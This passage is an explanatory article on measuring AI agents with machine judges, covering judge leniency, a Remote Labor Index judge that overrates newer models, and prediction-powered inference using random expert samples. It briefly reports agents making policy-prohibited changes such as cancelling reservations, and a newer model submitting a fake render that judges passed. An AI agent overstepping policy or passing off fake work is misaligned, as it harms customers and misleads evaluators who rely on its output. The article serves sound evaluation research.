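The benchmark's scoring could have been at fault, so Im compared both the benchmark and the judge with the human labels. The benchmark agreed with people an estimated 82% of the time on whether the agent had handled the request correctly, and the judge agreed 58% of the time. Passing every conversation would have produced 57% agreement. Im's figures imply that the judge accepted about 97% of successful conversations and 92% of failed ones. At those rates, a true 20-point gap between two agents' success rates would shrink to about one point in the judge's scores.

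In 11 of the labelled conversations, the agent made a change that the company's policy prohibited, such as cancelling a reservation that the customer had no right to cancel. The judge passed all 11, probably in part because such conversations can end politely with a satisfied customer. A simple program caught all 11 by checking only whether the agent had changed the database when it shouldn't have. The program had an advantage, because it used the benchmark's information about which tasks required a change.

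The judge was GPT-4.1 mini, a small model from 2025, so current models should do better. The strongest judge Im tried passed six of the 11 incorrect conversations. When Im also gave it the company's policy, it rejected all 11, but also most of the correct ones.

Running this judge several times and taking the majority would change almost none of its verdicts, because repetition reduces occasion noise and this judge had very little. Its problem was a bias towards passing everything, which repetition would not correct.

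Consistency is a poor guide for choosing a judge. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) compared two small AI models as judges by having each score the same answers repeatedly. One gave identical scores every time for 97.3% of answers and the other for 92.3%, but the less consistent judge's scores were closer to human scores.

Switching to another judge usually changes more verdicts than rerunning the same one. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), a judge agreed with itself 86% of the time and with other judges 76% of the time. Judges differ partly in how strict they are. In *ARE-bench* (2026), a test of agents' research skills, two judges marked the same 9,874 checklist items and agreed on 93% of them (kappa 0.72), but one passed 82% of the items and the other 88%. The ranking of the agents stayed mostly the same. *Beyond fabrication* (2026), which checked numbers in papers written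 by AI agents, also found that a second judge was more lenient to every agent but ranked them similarly.

### A judge tuned on older agents

For the Remote Labor Index, the Center for AI Safety built a machine judge, an AI agent that opens the AI's deliverable and the professional's and decides whether a client would accept the AI's work. The developers adjusted the judge's threshold until its pass rate for four older agents roughly matched the 3.3% from human graders. They then used the judge on two newer models.

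| | Human graders | Machine judge |
|---|---|---|
| Four older agents | 3.3% | about 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

The judge's ranking of the models correlated at 0.90 with the human ranking, so the Center for AI Safety considers the judge useful for tracking relative progress, but not for measuring pass rates. The correlation is high partly because the older agents and the new ones differ so much. The judge's scores for GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 were less than a point apart, too close to rank the two with confidence.

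If the human verdicts are correct, fixed error rates can't explain the judge's overestimate for GPT-5.5. The judge's pass rate for the older agents was 3.3%, so it can have accepted at most about 3.4% of their bad work. At that rate, its pass rate for GPT-5.5 would have been at most about 9.4%, even if it had accepted every good deliverable. To reach 17.9%, it must have accepted at least 12% of GPT-5.5's bad work, nearly four times the maximum for the older agents.

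Newer agents' bad work probably looks more convincing. A judge has to open the 3D project and inspect the 3D model to see that GPT-5.5's bathroom render was fake, and the Center for AI Safety notes that today's agents are weak at using such software. *Trace2Eval* (2026), which evaluates coding agents, also found its machine judge less accurate on several criteria that require running or viewing the work.

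A machine judge can also become too harsh on new agents. Ameur and colleagues cite an analysis of web-browsing agents. Depending on the judge, machine judges recognised 84–88% of successes when the agent had taken few steps, but only 18–48% when it had taken many. An agent that succeeds by working for longer would therefore get too low a score. An evaluator can't predict whether a judge will be too harsh or too lenient on a new agent without having experts grade some of that agent's work.

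### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference combines cheap machine verdicts with a small number of expert ones. Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced it in *Science* in 2023. The machine judge grades every deliverable, and experts grade a random sample without seeing the judge's verdicts. With 1 for acceptance and 0 for rejection, the estimate is:

corrected pass rate = judge's pass rate on all deliverables − average of (judge's verdict − expert's verdict) in the sample

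The second term estimates the judge's bias. Suppose a judge accepts 44% of 1,000 deliverables, and experts grade a random sample of 100. In that sample, the judge accepts seven deliverables that the experts reject and rejects three that they accept. Its pass rate is too high by (7 − 3) / 100, or 4 percentage points, so the corrected pass rate is 40%.

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) shows that this estimate is unbiased whatever the judge's error rates. But a bad judge makes it less precise. The second column below uses invented figures that resemble the Center for AI Safety's results for GPT-5.5.

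| | Fairly accurate judge | Judge tuned on older agents |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's pass rate on 1,000 deliverables | 44% | 18% |
| Sample of 100: judge accepts, experts reject | 7 | 12 |
| Sample of 100: judge rejects, experts accept | 3 | 1 |
| Corrected pass rate | 40% | 7% |
| Standard error | 3.4 points | 3.4 points |
| Standard error using only the 100 expert verdicts | 4.9 points | 2.6 points |

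With the fairly accurate judge, the corrected estimate is as precise as one based on about 210 expert verdicts alone. With the other judge, the evaluator would do better to ignore the machine verdicts. A later version of the method avoids this problem by giving the judge less weight when it is less informative. For this second judge, the best weight reduces the standard error to about 2.3 points, slightly less than with the experts alone.

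Kohli cites a 2025 proof by Florian Dorner and colleagues that no correction of this kind can reduce the number of expert labels needed by more than half if the judge is no more capable than the model it grades. The judge will often be no more capable when evaluators test the most capable agents.

The expert sample has to include the newest agents because the correction only removes the judge's bias on the work experts graded. On the four older agents, the Center for AI Safety's judge was about 0.3 points too low. Applying that correction to GPT-5.5 would give 18.2%, which is even further from the human graders' 6.25% than the judge's uncorrected score.

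Ameur and colleagues measured the same problem in a partly simulated benchmark with four agents. When they reused one pair of judge error rates for every agent, the pass rates were wrong by up to 24.5 points, and the ranking was wrong in all 250 attempts. When experts graded a random sample of the work and the judge only filled in the rest, the bias stayed below 0.3 points.

The sample must also be random. If experts check only deliverables that the judge accepted, they will miss all of its false rejections. An evaluator can still have experts check some kinds of work more often, as long as every deliverable has a known chance of selection and the analysis gives more weight to the kinds checked less often. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) tested a related method with judges that were too lenient, shared most of their errors,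 or gave reversed verdicts on about 8% of the items. The intervals stayed valid in all three cases because they relied on the random expert checks.

Evaluators may be tempted to stop grading as soon as one agent seems to be ahead. In simulations by Ameur and colleagues, ordinary 95% confidence intervals recalculated after every task contained the true values at every check in only 53.5% of runs. Intervals designed for repeated checking did so in 99.5% of runs, but they were wider.

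Prediction-powered inference estimates the pass rate that experts would have given if they had graded every deliverable. If the experts reject 30% of good work, both that pass rate and the estimate of it will be too low by the same amount. But the experts grade only a small sample, so the evaluator may be able to afford three independent graders for each deliverable in it, and to add some deliverables known to be good to measure how much good work the graders still reject.
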